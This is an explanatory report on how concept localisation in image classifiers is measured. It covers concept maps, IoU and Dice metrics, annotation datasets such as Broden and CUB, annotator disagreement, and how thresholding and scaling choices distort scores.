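# Evaluating concept localisation in vision models without ground truth

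## What does it mean to say where a model sees a concept?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods describe an image classifier's decision in terms of concepts. A concept is a property, part, material or object that a person can name and a model may represent, such as "hooked beak" or, on a knee X-ray, "bone spur". Many of these methods also produce a concept map, a heatmap showing how strongly the model's representation of one concept responds at each location in the image. A radiologist who reads "bone spur" beside a diagnosis will want to know which part of the knee prompted that label. Concept localisation metrics are meant to check whether the map highlights the right place.

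Sometimes a concept map plainly seems not to mark the part of the image that the concept names. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) examines a classifier for Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 species. For each species, the classifier's final step multiplies 112 concept scores by that species' weights and adds up the results, so anyone can see which concepts contributed most. For a photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch, which the model classified correctly, "grey leg" was among the four largest contributions, but its concept map covers the bird's entire body. In another photograph, the map for "blue crown" highlights the area around the leg.

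### Detection, localisation and faithfulness

Detection means deciding whether the nuthatch photograph shows a grey leg at all, which takes only a yes or no for the whole image. Localisation concerns whether the heatmap falls on the leg, and checking it requires a record of where the leg is. Faithfulness is the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. Here it concerns whether the model uses the leg, meaning that its "grey leg" score depends on those pixels and its species prediction depends on that score. Localisation metrics mostly measure alignment instead, which is agreement between a heatmap and where people say the concept is.

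A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Detection itself can fail. For an American redstart, for example, Aysel and colleagues found "white throat" at the top of the list, although the bird's throat is black. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of error in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Many recent methods use CLIP to score concepts without human labels. When a concept is absent, no location for it is correct, so a localisation score is meaningless.

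Detection can succeed while localisation fails. The best-known examples come from concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed these as classifiers that first predict named concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) traced the concept predictions of such models back to the pixels. On images where the models had predicted the concepts correctly, the resulting map for "wing pattern" spread over the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg.

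A model can predict leg colour correctly without seeing the leg because of how the training labels were made. The CUB concept labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network that recognises a crow by its head can then be scored correct on "black wing" even when the wings are out of frame. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that predictions about a body part did not require the part to be visible. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy (about 97 per cent on the birds) as a sign that the predicted concepts line up with the true ones, but that inference seems too hasty, since a model can score well on these labels without using the part a concept describes.

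*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to think that location matters even when the concept label is right. One selling point of bottleneck models is that a person can overrule a concept score and watch the class prediction change. Suppose the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the look of the species. The final classifier has learned to use that score as evidence of species, so a person who inspects the beak and corrects the score enters a number that means something different from what they intended. Margeloiu and colleagues allow that such interventions can still give some understanding of which concepts matter when the concepts are correctly predicted.

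Faithfulness can fail even when the concept map is perfect. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish concept scores that rest on the wrong image evidence from class predictions that bypass the concept scores, for instance through extra internal features. A concept map cannot reveal such a bypass.

Conversely, if the nuthatch classifier computes "grey leg" from the bird's general appearance, a map over the whole bird is badly aligned with the leg but entirely faithful to the model. A low localisation score cannot distinguish this from a case where the model responds to the leg and the map-making procedure smears the response. Aysel and colleagues concede that their own maps may not capture the concept's location correctly, since the classifier they studied was not designed to produce maps.

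### Where concept maps come from

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The grids get smaller in later layers. The ResNet networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), still common in this literature, take crops of 224 by 224 pixels. Their last convolutional stage has a grid of only 7 by 7 at every depth from 18 to 152 layers, according to the specification that *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) reprints, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

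The simplest concept map is a single channel, chosen because its high values tend to coincide with the concept. This is the idea behind the method Network Dissection. But concepts and channels rarely correspond one to one. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) compared the top two candidate channels for each concept and found that the one with the higher matching score was not always the better map, and that the better choice changed from image to image.

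Most methods therefore combine channels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives one way to choose the weights. The method records the network's activations for a set of images with the concept and a set of random images without it, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Any two sets of images will yield such a vector, meaningful or not, so Kim and colleagues refit it against many random sets and discard concepts whose results are unstable. They used the vector to measure how much a class score rises when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. This test bears on faithfulness and doesn't involve a map.

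Aysel and colleagues turned the vector into a map. Write A_k(x, y) for the value of channel k at grid cell (x, y), and c_k for the vector's entry for that channel. Up to a constant factor the map is

M(x, y) = Σ_k c_k · A_k(x, y).

Their classifier computes the concept score by averaging each channel over the grid and then taking the weighted sum. Weighting first and averaging afterwards gives the same number, so the concept score is exactly the average of the map M over the cells, and M breaks the score down by cell. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had used the same reordering to make class heatmaps, which show the locations that mattered for the predicted class rather than for a named concept.

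In this report, concept localisation always means location in the image. The literature also uses "locating" a concept to mean finding it inside the network, for example by fitting a concept activation vector. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews the field that ties concepts to vectors in a network's internal space, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) looks for the directions of 148 concepts inside one ResNet. When Kim and colleagues write about where concepts are learned, they mean in which layer.

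For a bottleneck model, the weights can come from gradients. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes how much an output of the network would change with a small change in each cell of each channel, then averages these gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel. The map is again the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero. The output is usually a class score, but it can be any differentiable output, including a concept score. *SketchXplain* (2026) uses Grad-CAM in this way and separately reports whether each concept is predicted to be present, where its cues lie (one map per concept), and how much it counts towards the class. When the score is a weighted sum of averaged channels, the gradient weights equal the original weights up to scale, and the two kinds of map agree except in the negative cells. Other gradient methods, including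 those Margeloiu and colleagues used, compute gradients with respect to the pixels and so avoid the coarse grid.

Newer work often starts from a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and mixes information between patches through a mechanism called attention. Researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It is trained to reconstruct the original vector accurately while keeping few features active at once, and the features it learns have no names. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on the vectors of single patches, as do Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues in *CFM* (2026). Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues point out that the strengths of one feature across all the patches can then serve as a heatmap.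 They name each feature after training by matching it to the closest entry in a large vocabulary.

A weakness of all maps built from cells or patches is that a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside the cell's position. In a standard ResNet, the region that feeds one late cell covers most or all of the image, as Saralajew and colleagues note. For one of their tests, they switched to a network in which each cell depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show the same problem in a transformer. One feature, which they label "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but it was driven by pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand, and at layer 22 about 14 per cent were most active in places that did not match the patches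 responsible. They acknowledge that their judgement of a mismatch was subjective, but the phenomenon is hard to dispute.

### From a coarse grid to a full-size heatmap

The heatmap in a published figure looks smooth and detailed because software has enlarged it. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each new pixel a distance-weighted average of the nearest cell values. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses it for both transformers and convolutional networks. The enlargement adds no information, so if a nuthatch's leg is ten pixels wide and a cell is thirty-two, even an ideal response to the leg will also cover parts of the belly and the branch.

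The evidence on how much a coarse grid harms localisation comes from class heatmaps, though the grid works the same way for concepts. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the 7 by 7 grid of the network GoogLeNet prevented accurate localisation. They removed some late layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, added a new layer and retrained. The share of ImageNet photographs with a localisation error (allowing five guesses at the class) fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, even though classification got slightly worse.

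*MalariAI* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with crops of blood cells only 64 pixels wide. At the conventional layer, the grid was about 2 by 2, and the share of the heatmap inside the cell's box was indistinguishable from chance, the score an unrelated heatmap would get. A layer with a 4 by 4 grid beat chance, but a slightly shallower layer with the same grid did not, so resolution cannot fully explain the results.

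### Precision, recall, IoU and Dice

To put a number on localisation, researchers most often compare two masks. The annotation mask is the set of pixels that people marked as belonging to the concept. The other mask comes from the heatmap by binarisation, which keeps the locations above some threshold and drops the rest. A location in both masks is a true positive (TP). A location only in the heatmap's mask is a false positive (FP), and one only in the annotation mask is a false negative (FN). Everything outside both is a true negative. Four scores follow:

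- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the highlighted area that is correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the concept that the heatmap covers.
- Intersection over union, or IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the area the masks share divided by the area that either covers.
- Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the shared area divided by the average size of the two masks.

In an invented example, an image of a nuthatch is divided into a 7 by 7 grid. The bird fills 12 of the 49 cells, and its legs fill 2 of those 12. One map highlights the whole bird, and another highlights only 2 cells, one on the legs and one beside them.

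| Map | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Two cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The whole-bird map has perfect recall, but so would a map that highlighted the entire photograph, and a map that highlighted only a single cell on one leg would have perfect precision. IoU and Dice penalise both missed areas and wrongly highlighted ones. On any one image they rank two maps the same way, because Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but their averages over several images can rank two methods differently. A method with an IoU of 1 on one image and 0 on another has a mean IoU and a mean Dice of 0.50. A method with an IoU of 0.45 on both images has a lower mean IoU but a higher mean Dice, 0.62.

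None of the four formulas counts true negatives. This is an advantage for small concepts, because counting them would give a blank map a high score for agreeing with the annotation on 47 of the 49 cells.

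## Why is there rarely a correct answer to compare with?

All four formulas need an annotation mask, and nobody has drawn one for most concepts in most images. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) name the scarcity of fine-grained annotations as a limit on validating concept-based explanations in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*. Paying for more annotations would solve only part of the problem, because some concepts are hard to outline, and even a perfect outline shows where people see a concept, which may not be the region a model uses to detect it.

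### What Broden and CUB contain

The best-known collection of outlined concepts is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe how they merged five older datasets into it, so that Network Dissection could match channels to concepts. Schwalbe counts 63,305 images and 1,197 concept labels, with 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (The categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear in more than one.)

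Much of this labelling doesn't help evaluate localisation. A texture label or a scene label such as "bedroom" applies to the whole image, so a heatmap could highlight any spot and be right. The colour labels vary from pixel to pixel, but software assigned them.

Objects, parts and materials have labelled outlines, but only in some images. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) describes a cleaned version of Broden with 57,095 images. Of these, 32,313 come from ADE20K and the Pascal datasets, the only sources of part labels, and the rest come from a dataset of materials and a dataset of textures. A chair leg may therefore be visible in a photograph from the materials dataset but have no label, and a map that highlighted it would be counted as a false positive. Zhou, Bau and colleagues avoid this by scoring a concept only on images that have at least one label of the same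 category.

The merging also discarded detail. A pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in its source dataset is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, so nobody can use it to test a map for left legs. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a channel gets a poor score if it responds to something people would recognise but Broden does not label. Some researchers use only the parts of Broden that suit their work. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) kept two of the source datasets because their concepts do not necessarily fill the image.

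At least one derivative of Broden contains labelling errors. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a repackaged version that has cropped images for 170 concepts instead of masks. They inspected by hand the concepts that their image-and-text model handled worst, found that the labels were wrong, and dropped 27 concepts, including "beak", "eye" and "mouth". Anyone who fits a "beak" vector to those crops will get a bad map for reasons unrelated to the network under study. These errors don't show that the original Broden masks are wrong.

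None of CUB's 112 concepts has an outline. The only location data Aysel and colleagues could use were points marking the centres of 12 body parts. They matched 89 concepts to a part, using the beak's point for "hooked seabird beak" and the wing's for "solid wing". The other 23, which concern things like overall size and shape, matched no part. A point also doesn't show how far a part extends, so it can't be used to calculate IoU, although other metrics can use it.

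### What an outline costs

Datasets of outlined parts have grown a good deal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, compare their own collection with earlier ones (for ADE20K they count only categories with more than ten part outlines):

| Dataset | Kinds of object | Kinds of part | Images | Part outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes Panoptic-Parts | 5 | 23 | 3,500 | 100,000 |
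| Pascal-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 363,500 |
| ADE20K | 80 | 566 | 12,600 | 193,200 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 | 641,400 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 112,000 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 | 406,400 |

*PARTONOMY* (2025) adds 534 kinds of object with 1,976 parts specific to them. Such totals depend on what counts as a separate part. For example, Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues report 89 kinds of part in Pascal-Part, not 193. Part outlines also don't always match concepts. An outlined wing can be used for "striped wing" only if someone has also recorded the stripes.

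Outlining a part means following its whole boundary, whereas a point takes one click and a box takes two, at opposite corners. For PartImageNet++, fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining the parts in 91,000 images, or roughly five minutes an image. The other 9,000 images came from the older PartImageNet. Dividing the hours by all the outlines gives 71 seconds each, but the true figure is higher because some of the outlines already existed. At 71 seconds each, outlining 12 body parts in each of CUB's 11,800 or so photographs would take about 2,800 hours, assuming every part is visible.

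People can make object masks faster with help from a segmentation model. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators*, Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019) found this combination three times as fast as using polygon-drawing tools. Leaving the work entirely to a model is riskier when the masks are of object parts. Li and colleagues tried Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and found that it performed poorly where the edge between two parts was faint, as on a camel, and that it didn't label its masks.

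### Four sources of fuzziness

Even if someone paid for all the outlines, some concepts would still be a matter of degree and others would have no outline to draw. People would also outline the same concept differently, and the model's grid might be too coarse to represent what they drew.

Whether a pixel belongs to a concept can be a matter of degree, as with an animal's neck. Li and colleagues required the parts of an object to cover all of it without overlapping, except where one part contains another, as a ram's head contains its horns. They divided most four-legged animals into head, body, foot and tail, so the annotator has to assign the neck to the head or the body and draw a line where the animal has none. "Mainly yellow" depends on both how yellow a feather must be to count and how much of the bird must be yellow. In *Invisible Marker* (2019), three people outlined an object with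 fine powder around it. One left the powder out, another tried to include all of it, and the third drew something in between. None of the three outlines is clearly wrong. *ReferEverything* (2024) marks uncertain areas, such as those in glowing water, "ignore" and leaves them out of the score. This makes the score more reliable, but it no longer covers the difficult pixels.

Other concepts have no outline of their own, so more careful annotation would not help. "Perching-like shape", one of the CUB concepts, describes the whole bird's form, and an outline of the bird would be the same for any other shape concept. "Shorter-than-head bill" compares the bill with the head, so an outline of the bill alone leaves out evidence a person needs to judge it.

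Even when a concept has an outline, annotators disagree about it, though their outlines of whole objects mostly overlap. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) reports a mean IoU of 0.90 between pairs of annotators who outlined the same kitchen objects, and cites about 0.80 for polygons in the COCO dataset. *LVIS* (2019) reports 0.85 for 5,000 images annotated twice. These averages somewhat overstate agreement, because the LVIS figure omits any pair of outlines with an IoU below 0.5, and the VISOR figure covers only objects that all five annotators outlined. For 13 per cent of the objects on the VISOR list, some annotators drew an outline and others drew nothing.

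Parts are likely to do worse because they are smaller and thinner. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) compared doubly annotated images from three datasets and found that consistency depended heavily on an object's size. The arithmetic is simple for long strips. If two people draw strips of equal width w, and one strip lies a distance δ to the side of the other, then

IoU = (w − δ) / (w + δ).

A shift of 3 pixels gives an IoU of 0.94 for a body 100 pixels wide, but only 0.54 for a leg 10 pixels wide.

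That formula comes from *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies faint bands in electron-diffraction images. The difficulty is the same as in photographs, because the bands fade gradually and the mask has to end somewhere. Two experienced people independently outlined the bands in 15 images, and the IoU between their outlines was only 0.55. Both drew regions about twice as large as the original annotator's, and their overlap with the originals was about 0.40. A network trained on the original style of outline overlapped with the two new sets to about the same degree, because it had learned to mark narrow bands. So a score against one person's outlines partly measures whether a map matches that person's drawing habits.

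The instructions given to annotators also affect their outlines. *EgoMaize* (2026) asked four people to outline maize plants in ten difficult images. Their mean IoU was 0.82 for the visible parts of each plant, but 0.59 when they also had to draw the parts hidden behind other plants. An annotator outlining a half-hidden wing must likewise either include the hidden part or leave it out.

In PartImageNet++, one person outlined all 100 images of a category. This keeps the outlines consistent, but it means we can't tell how differently a second person would have drawn them. Merging several people's outlines also involves arbitrary choices. For example, *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* (Hamzaoui, Montagne et al., 2023) shows that a widely used merging algorithm gives a different consensus when the image has more background.

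The model's coarse grid makes the comparison imprecise even when the annotators agree perfectly. Enlarging the map to the size of the outline blurs the map, and shrinking the outline to the size of the map makes the annotation imprecise instead. If a cell counts as "leg" only when the leg fills at least half of it, a leg 10 pixels wide that runs straight down a 32-pixel cell disappears from the annotation mask, because it fills only 31 per cent of the cell. On a 28 by 28 grid the cells are 8 pixels wide and the leg stays in the mask, but grids that fine come from earlier layers, whose features are less developed.

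### Where people see a concept and where the model finds it

A network may recognise foxes partly by the vegetation around them, because most photographs of foxes include vegetation. Even an exact outline of the fox would then miss some of the evidence the network uses. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much concept maps depend on such surroundings.

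Their concept vectors come from a linear classifier trained on individual grid cells rather than whole images. It separates cells inside a concept's annotation mask from cells outside it, and applying it to every cell of a new image gives a concept map. In the version that scored better, they fitted one vector per image and averaged the results. They then used the annotation masks to cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto ten kinds of background, from forests to engine rooms. The object and its outline stay the same, so the correct answer does too, and only the background can change the IoU.

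IoU changed a good deal with the background. Averaged over seven networks, the IoU for boats was 43 per cent lower among machinery than on a random mix of backgrounds, and 21 per cent higher on open land. Schwalbe and colleagues stress the danger that a network might miss animals on roads, but their figures support this rather weakly. IoU for the red fox fell by 15.8 per cent among machinery but by only 2.4 per cent on roads, and for the wild boar it did not fall on roads at all.

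A drop in IoU can also have more than one explanation. The vector may depend on familiar surroundings and fail to locate the object without them, or it may still locate the object but highlight something else as well. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest that machinery backgrounds may have their effect because they are rich in texture. The IoU for potted plants fell by 21 per cent against botanical backgrounds, where the map may have highlighted real plants that the mask did not include. Schwalbe's team filtered out backgrounds in which a classifier detected the concept, but they concede that this filter makes mistakes.

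Refitting the vectors on images with randomised backgrounds clearly changed their directions. The new vectors scored higher on images with swapped backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. The networks had not changed, so part of the bias must have come from the example images used to define the concept. Any bias that remains after refitting may come from the network itself.

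One way to respond to a gap between the human outline and the model's evidence is to treat the outline as the standard and count any departure from it as an error. Zhou, Bau and colleagues build this into their definition of interpretability as the degree of alignment with concepts that people can interpret. Aysel and colleagues argue for it from the user's side. A network could predict "hooves" from other features that hoofed animals tend to share, such as four legs and a diet of grass, but telling users that hooves were important for recognising a cow does not help them when the hooves are out of view. This seems right for a person who has to act on the explanation, since a radiologist will take "bone spur" to refer to the spur, whatever the network responded to.

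The other response is to treat the mismatch as a finding about the model. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest, for example, that a fox vector that works better in fields than on streets might reveal a flaw in the network. A low score may then be the most useful result for someone auditing a network. But the auditor first has to rule out more ordinary explanations, including an annotator's habits, a coarse grid and a poor choice of example images, and refitting on random backgrounds addresses only the last of these. The approach also still needs outlines, because Schwalbe and colleagues could not have cut out the foxes without them.

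## What happens when a heatmap is cut into a yes-or-no mask?

Even with a good annotation mask, evaluators must choose a threshold for the heatmap before computing IoU. That choice can change the score severalfold or reverse which of two heatmaps scores higher.

### Network Dissection and Net2Vec

Concept research took its usual way of cutting from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, the conference paper that introduced both the method and the Broden dataset. They wanted to compare networks by counting how many nameable concepts their channels match, so they treated every channel as a crude segmentation model for every concept in Broden. For a channel k and a concept c, the procedure is:

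1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's value at every grid cell.
2. Find the threshold T_k that only 0.5 per cent of those values exceed. The channel has this one threshold for the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the annotation mask by bilinear interpolation, placing each cell's value at the centre of the image region that feeds the cell.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map is at least T_k. They form the mask M_k(x) for image x.
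5. Compare these masks with the annotation masks L_c(x), adding up pixels over the images before dividing:

   IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Call the channel a detector for the concept if the result is above 0.04. A channel that passes for several concepts gets the label with the highest score.

The network's overall result is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

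The sums in step 5 cover every image with a label of the concept's category. For "leg", this includes images that have other labelled parts but no leg, where anything the channel highlights is a false positive. The score therefore mixes detection with localisation. A channel could mark legs perfectly wherever they appear and still score badly because it also responds to lamp stands.

Choosing the threshold by share prevents a channel from gaining an advantage from the scale of its values. One channel's values may run up to 2 and another's up to 100, but both mark half a per cent of the cells.

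Fong and Vedaldi (2018) kept the 0.5 per cent threshold in *Net2Vec* but list three changes to the rest of the method. They cut each grid before enlarging it, dropped the careful placement in step 3 to save time, and picked the best channel for each concept on one set of images and scored it on another, so that a channel that won by luck would lose its advantage. They also summed only over images that contain the concept, a change they do not list. Suppose that, in images with legs, a channel's masks and the legs overlap on 200 pixels and together cover 1,000. The IoU is 0.20. If the channel also marks 4,000 pixels in images that have other parts but no legs, the original sum gives 200/5,000, or 0.04. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same channel.

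Fong and Vedaldi mainly studied combinations of channels. They cut each channel at its own threshold, took a weighted sum of the zeros and ones, squashed the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and cut again at one half. On average these combinations beat the best single channel, by up to four times for some colours. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, later left out the first cut, because finding the top 0.5 per cent requires holding a whole dataset's activations in memory. This did not affect test performance, so the first threshold seems to be unnecessary, at least for combinations of channels.

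### How mask size limits the score

A mask's size alone restricts the IoU it can reach. Let the heatmap's mask cover a share a of all the pixels being compared, and let the concept cover a share c. The two can't share more than the smaller of them, and together they can't cover less than the larger. So

IoU ≤ min(a, c) / max(a, c).

A mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels can score at most 0.1 against a concept that covers 5 per cent, even if every pixel it marks is correct.

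Size also determines the chance level. If the mask has nothing to do with the concept, a share c of its pixels will fall on the concept anyway, so the overlap is about ac. The area that either covers is then a + c − ac, and

chance IoU ≈ ac / (a + c − ac).

This rises as either share grows. For a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, the two formulas give:

| Share the mask covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU of an unrelated mask |
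|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.050 |

For this concept, an unrelated mask covering a fifth of the pixels would pass Network Dissection's minimum score of 0.04. An unrelated mask covering 0.5 per cent would score far below that, so the strict threshold does protect against accidental matches. However, it also prevents even a well-placed mask from scoring far above 0.04.

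Both shares are fractions of all the pixels in the sum. If an object appears in only one photograph in a hundred and fills a fifth of each of those, its share is 0.2 per cent. The mask's share can also differ from 0.5 per cent, because a channel may fire more in the images that enter the sum than in the rest of the dataset. These two facts explain how some channels in Network Dissection reach an IoU of 0.3.

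The last row of the table matters in practice. Net2Vec's average scores for object parts were below 0.05, and Schwalbe points out that a white mask covering the whole of every image can do as well. Different training settings raised the scores considerably. Without the comparison with the white mask, a reader might have taken the low scores as evidence that networks barely represent body parts.

One remedy is to subtract chance. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe a variant of IoU that does this. For an image with n pixels, it replaces the overlap in the numerator by

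|M ∩ L| − r · |M| · |L| / n,

where r sets how heavily to penalise chance. With r = 1, an unrelated mask scores about zero. So does any mask compared with a scene label such as "bedroom", which fills the whole image and so overlaps with every mask completely.

### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues never explain it. Freiesleben also finds the results unimpressive, noting that the best example Bau and colleagues show reaches an IoU of only 0.30. Even in ResNet, which they rank as the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of the channels pass the threshold for any concept. About a quarter of the concepts have a channel that passes, though "airplane" has up to 37 such channels.

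Freiesleben takes an IoU of 0.30 to mean only a 30 per cent match between the regions, which is a little unfair. If the mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels and the concept covers 1.5 per cent, the highest possible IoU is 0.33, so 0.30 is close to perfect. But the same arithmetic makes it harder to defend a single IoU threshold, such as 0.04, for every concept. With a mask of 0.5 per cent, a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels cannot reach 0.04, however well the channel tracks it. For a concept that covers 0.5 per cent, 0.04 is a twenty-fifth of the highest possible IoU.

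Bau and colleagues reported in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues repeat in the later journal version, that changing the cutoff for counting a channel as a detector changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. This is a reasonable defence of the low cutoff for their purpose, and another of their experiments supports it. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of one layer, which mixes the channels without losing any information, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The cutoff was equally low before and after, so it cannot account for the drop.

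We can infer much less from a stable ranking of networks about whether a particular channel's label is right. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels, showing them 15 images per channel with the most strongly activated regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the limited range of colours and textures in Broden.

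Both conventions are still in use. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, again take the top 0.5 per cent and treat channels with an IoU below 0.04 as not interpretable. They label each channel with a logical formula of up to three concepts. For one channel, the standard search found "(table or sink) and white", with an IoU of 0.036. A more thorough search found "(white and table) or sink", which groups the same concepts differently and has an IoU of 0.040, right at the threshold.

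### Two maps, ten cells, three thresholds

So far the threshold has been a share. Many studies instead cut at a fixed value after scaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1. An invented image with ten cells in a row shows what can happen. The concept occupies cells 1 to 4, and two methods produce these maps:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
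| Map A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Map A puts nothing outside the concept but responds weakly to half of it. Map B responds strongly to the whole concept and spills over into four more cells. Cutting both at the same value gives:

| Threshold | Cells kept in A | IoU of A | Cells kept in B | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
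| 0.1 | 1–4 | 1.00 | 1–8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1–2 | 0.50 | 1–6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 1–4 | 1.00 |

Map A is perfect at a threshold of 0.1 but poor at 0.7, while map B is mediocre at 0.1 and perfect at 0.7. Only the threshold changed, and nothing in the image favours one threshold over another. A later section describes similar reversals between real explanation methods.

Cutting by share gives yet another result. If we keep the same number of top cells from each map, A and B tie however many we keep, because the four highest cells in both maps belong to the concept. A cut by share depends only on the order of the values, so it ignores that A is close to zero in cells 3 and 4, and that B is three-quarters as strong in cell 5 as in cell 4.

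All binarisation loses this sort of information. At a threshold of 0.5, the cell in A at 0.6 counts as much as the cell at 1, and a cell at 0.2 is treated the same as an empty one. Raising a cell from 0.49 to 0.51 adds it to the mask, but raising it from 0.51 to 1 has no effect.

Researchers choose their thresholds in different ways. Tokas and colleagues set one for each concept, at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean response in images that contain it. If the responses followed a bell curve, this would keep about 7 per cent of the patches, while Network Dissection's 0.5 per cent would correspond to nearly 2.6 standard deviations. Tokas and colleagues use the masks to hide a concept from the model and measure the effect. The correlation they used to judge their results was stable over a wide range of thresholds but fell sharply beyond 1.75 standard deviations, which they attribute to the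 masks becoming too small to cover the concept.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) usually tunes the share separately for each metric, picking the value that performs best on a small set of held-out neurons. This is fair to each metric, but two metrics may then be computed on different masks. Kuroki and Yamasaki avoid choosing a single threshold by computing IoU over a range of them, an approach the next section discusses.

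### What scaling does to the threshold

To use one threshold for every image, researchers usually rescale each heatmap first. The most common method is min-max scaling, which replaces each value v by

(v − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values in that image. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

This creates a peak in every image, including images without the concept. Suppose a nuthatch's legs are hidden behind a branch, and the values of the "grey leg" map run only from 0.01 to 0.03. After scaling they run from 0 to 1, and the map looks just as confident as one for a bird whose legs are in plain view. Any threshold up to 1 will mark something. (If all the values are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.)

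Even when the target is present, a single unusual value can spoil the mask. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, using class heatmaps, where the arithmetic is the same. If a map's values run from −0.1 to 0.4 and its background is near zero, min-max scaling moves the background to about 0.2, below a threshold of 0.5. A single cell with a value of −1.6 would move the background to about 0.8, and the mask would cover nearly the whole image. They found such low outliers were not rare.

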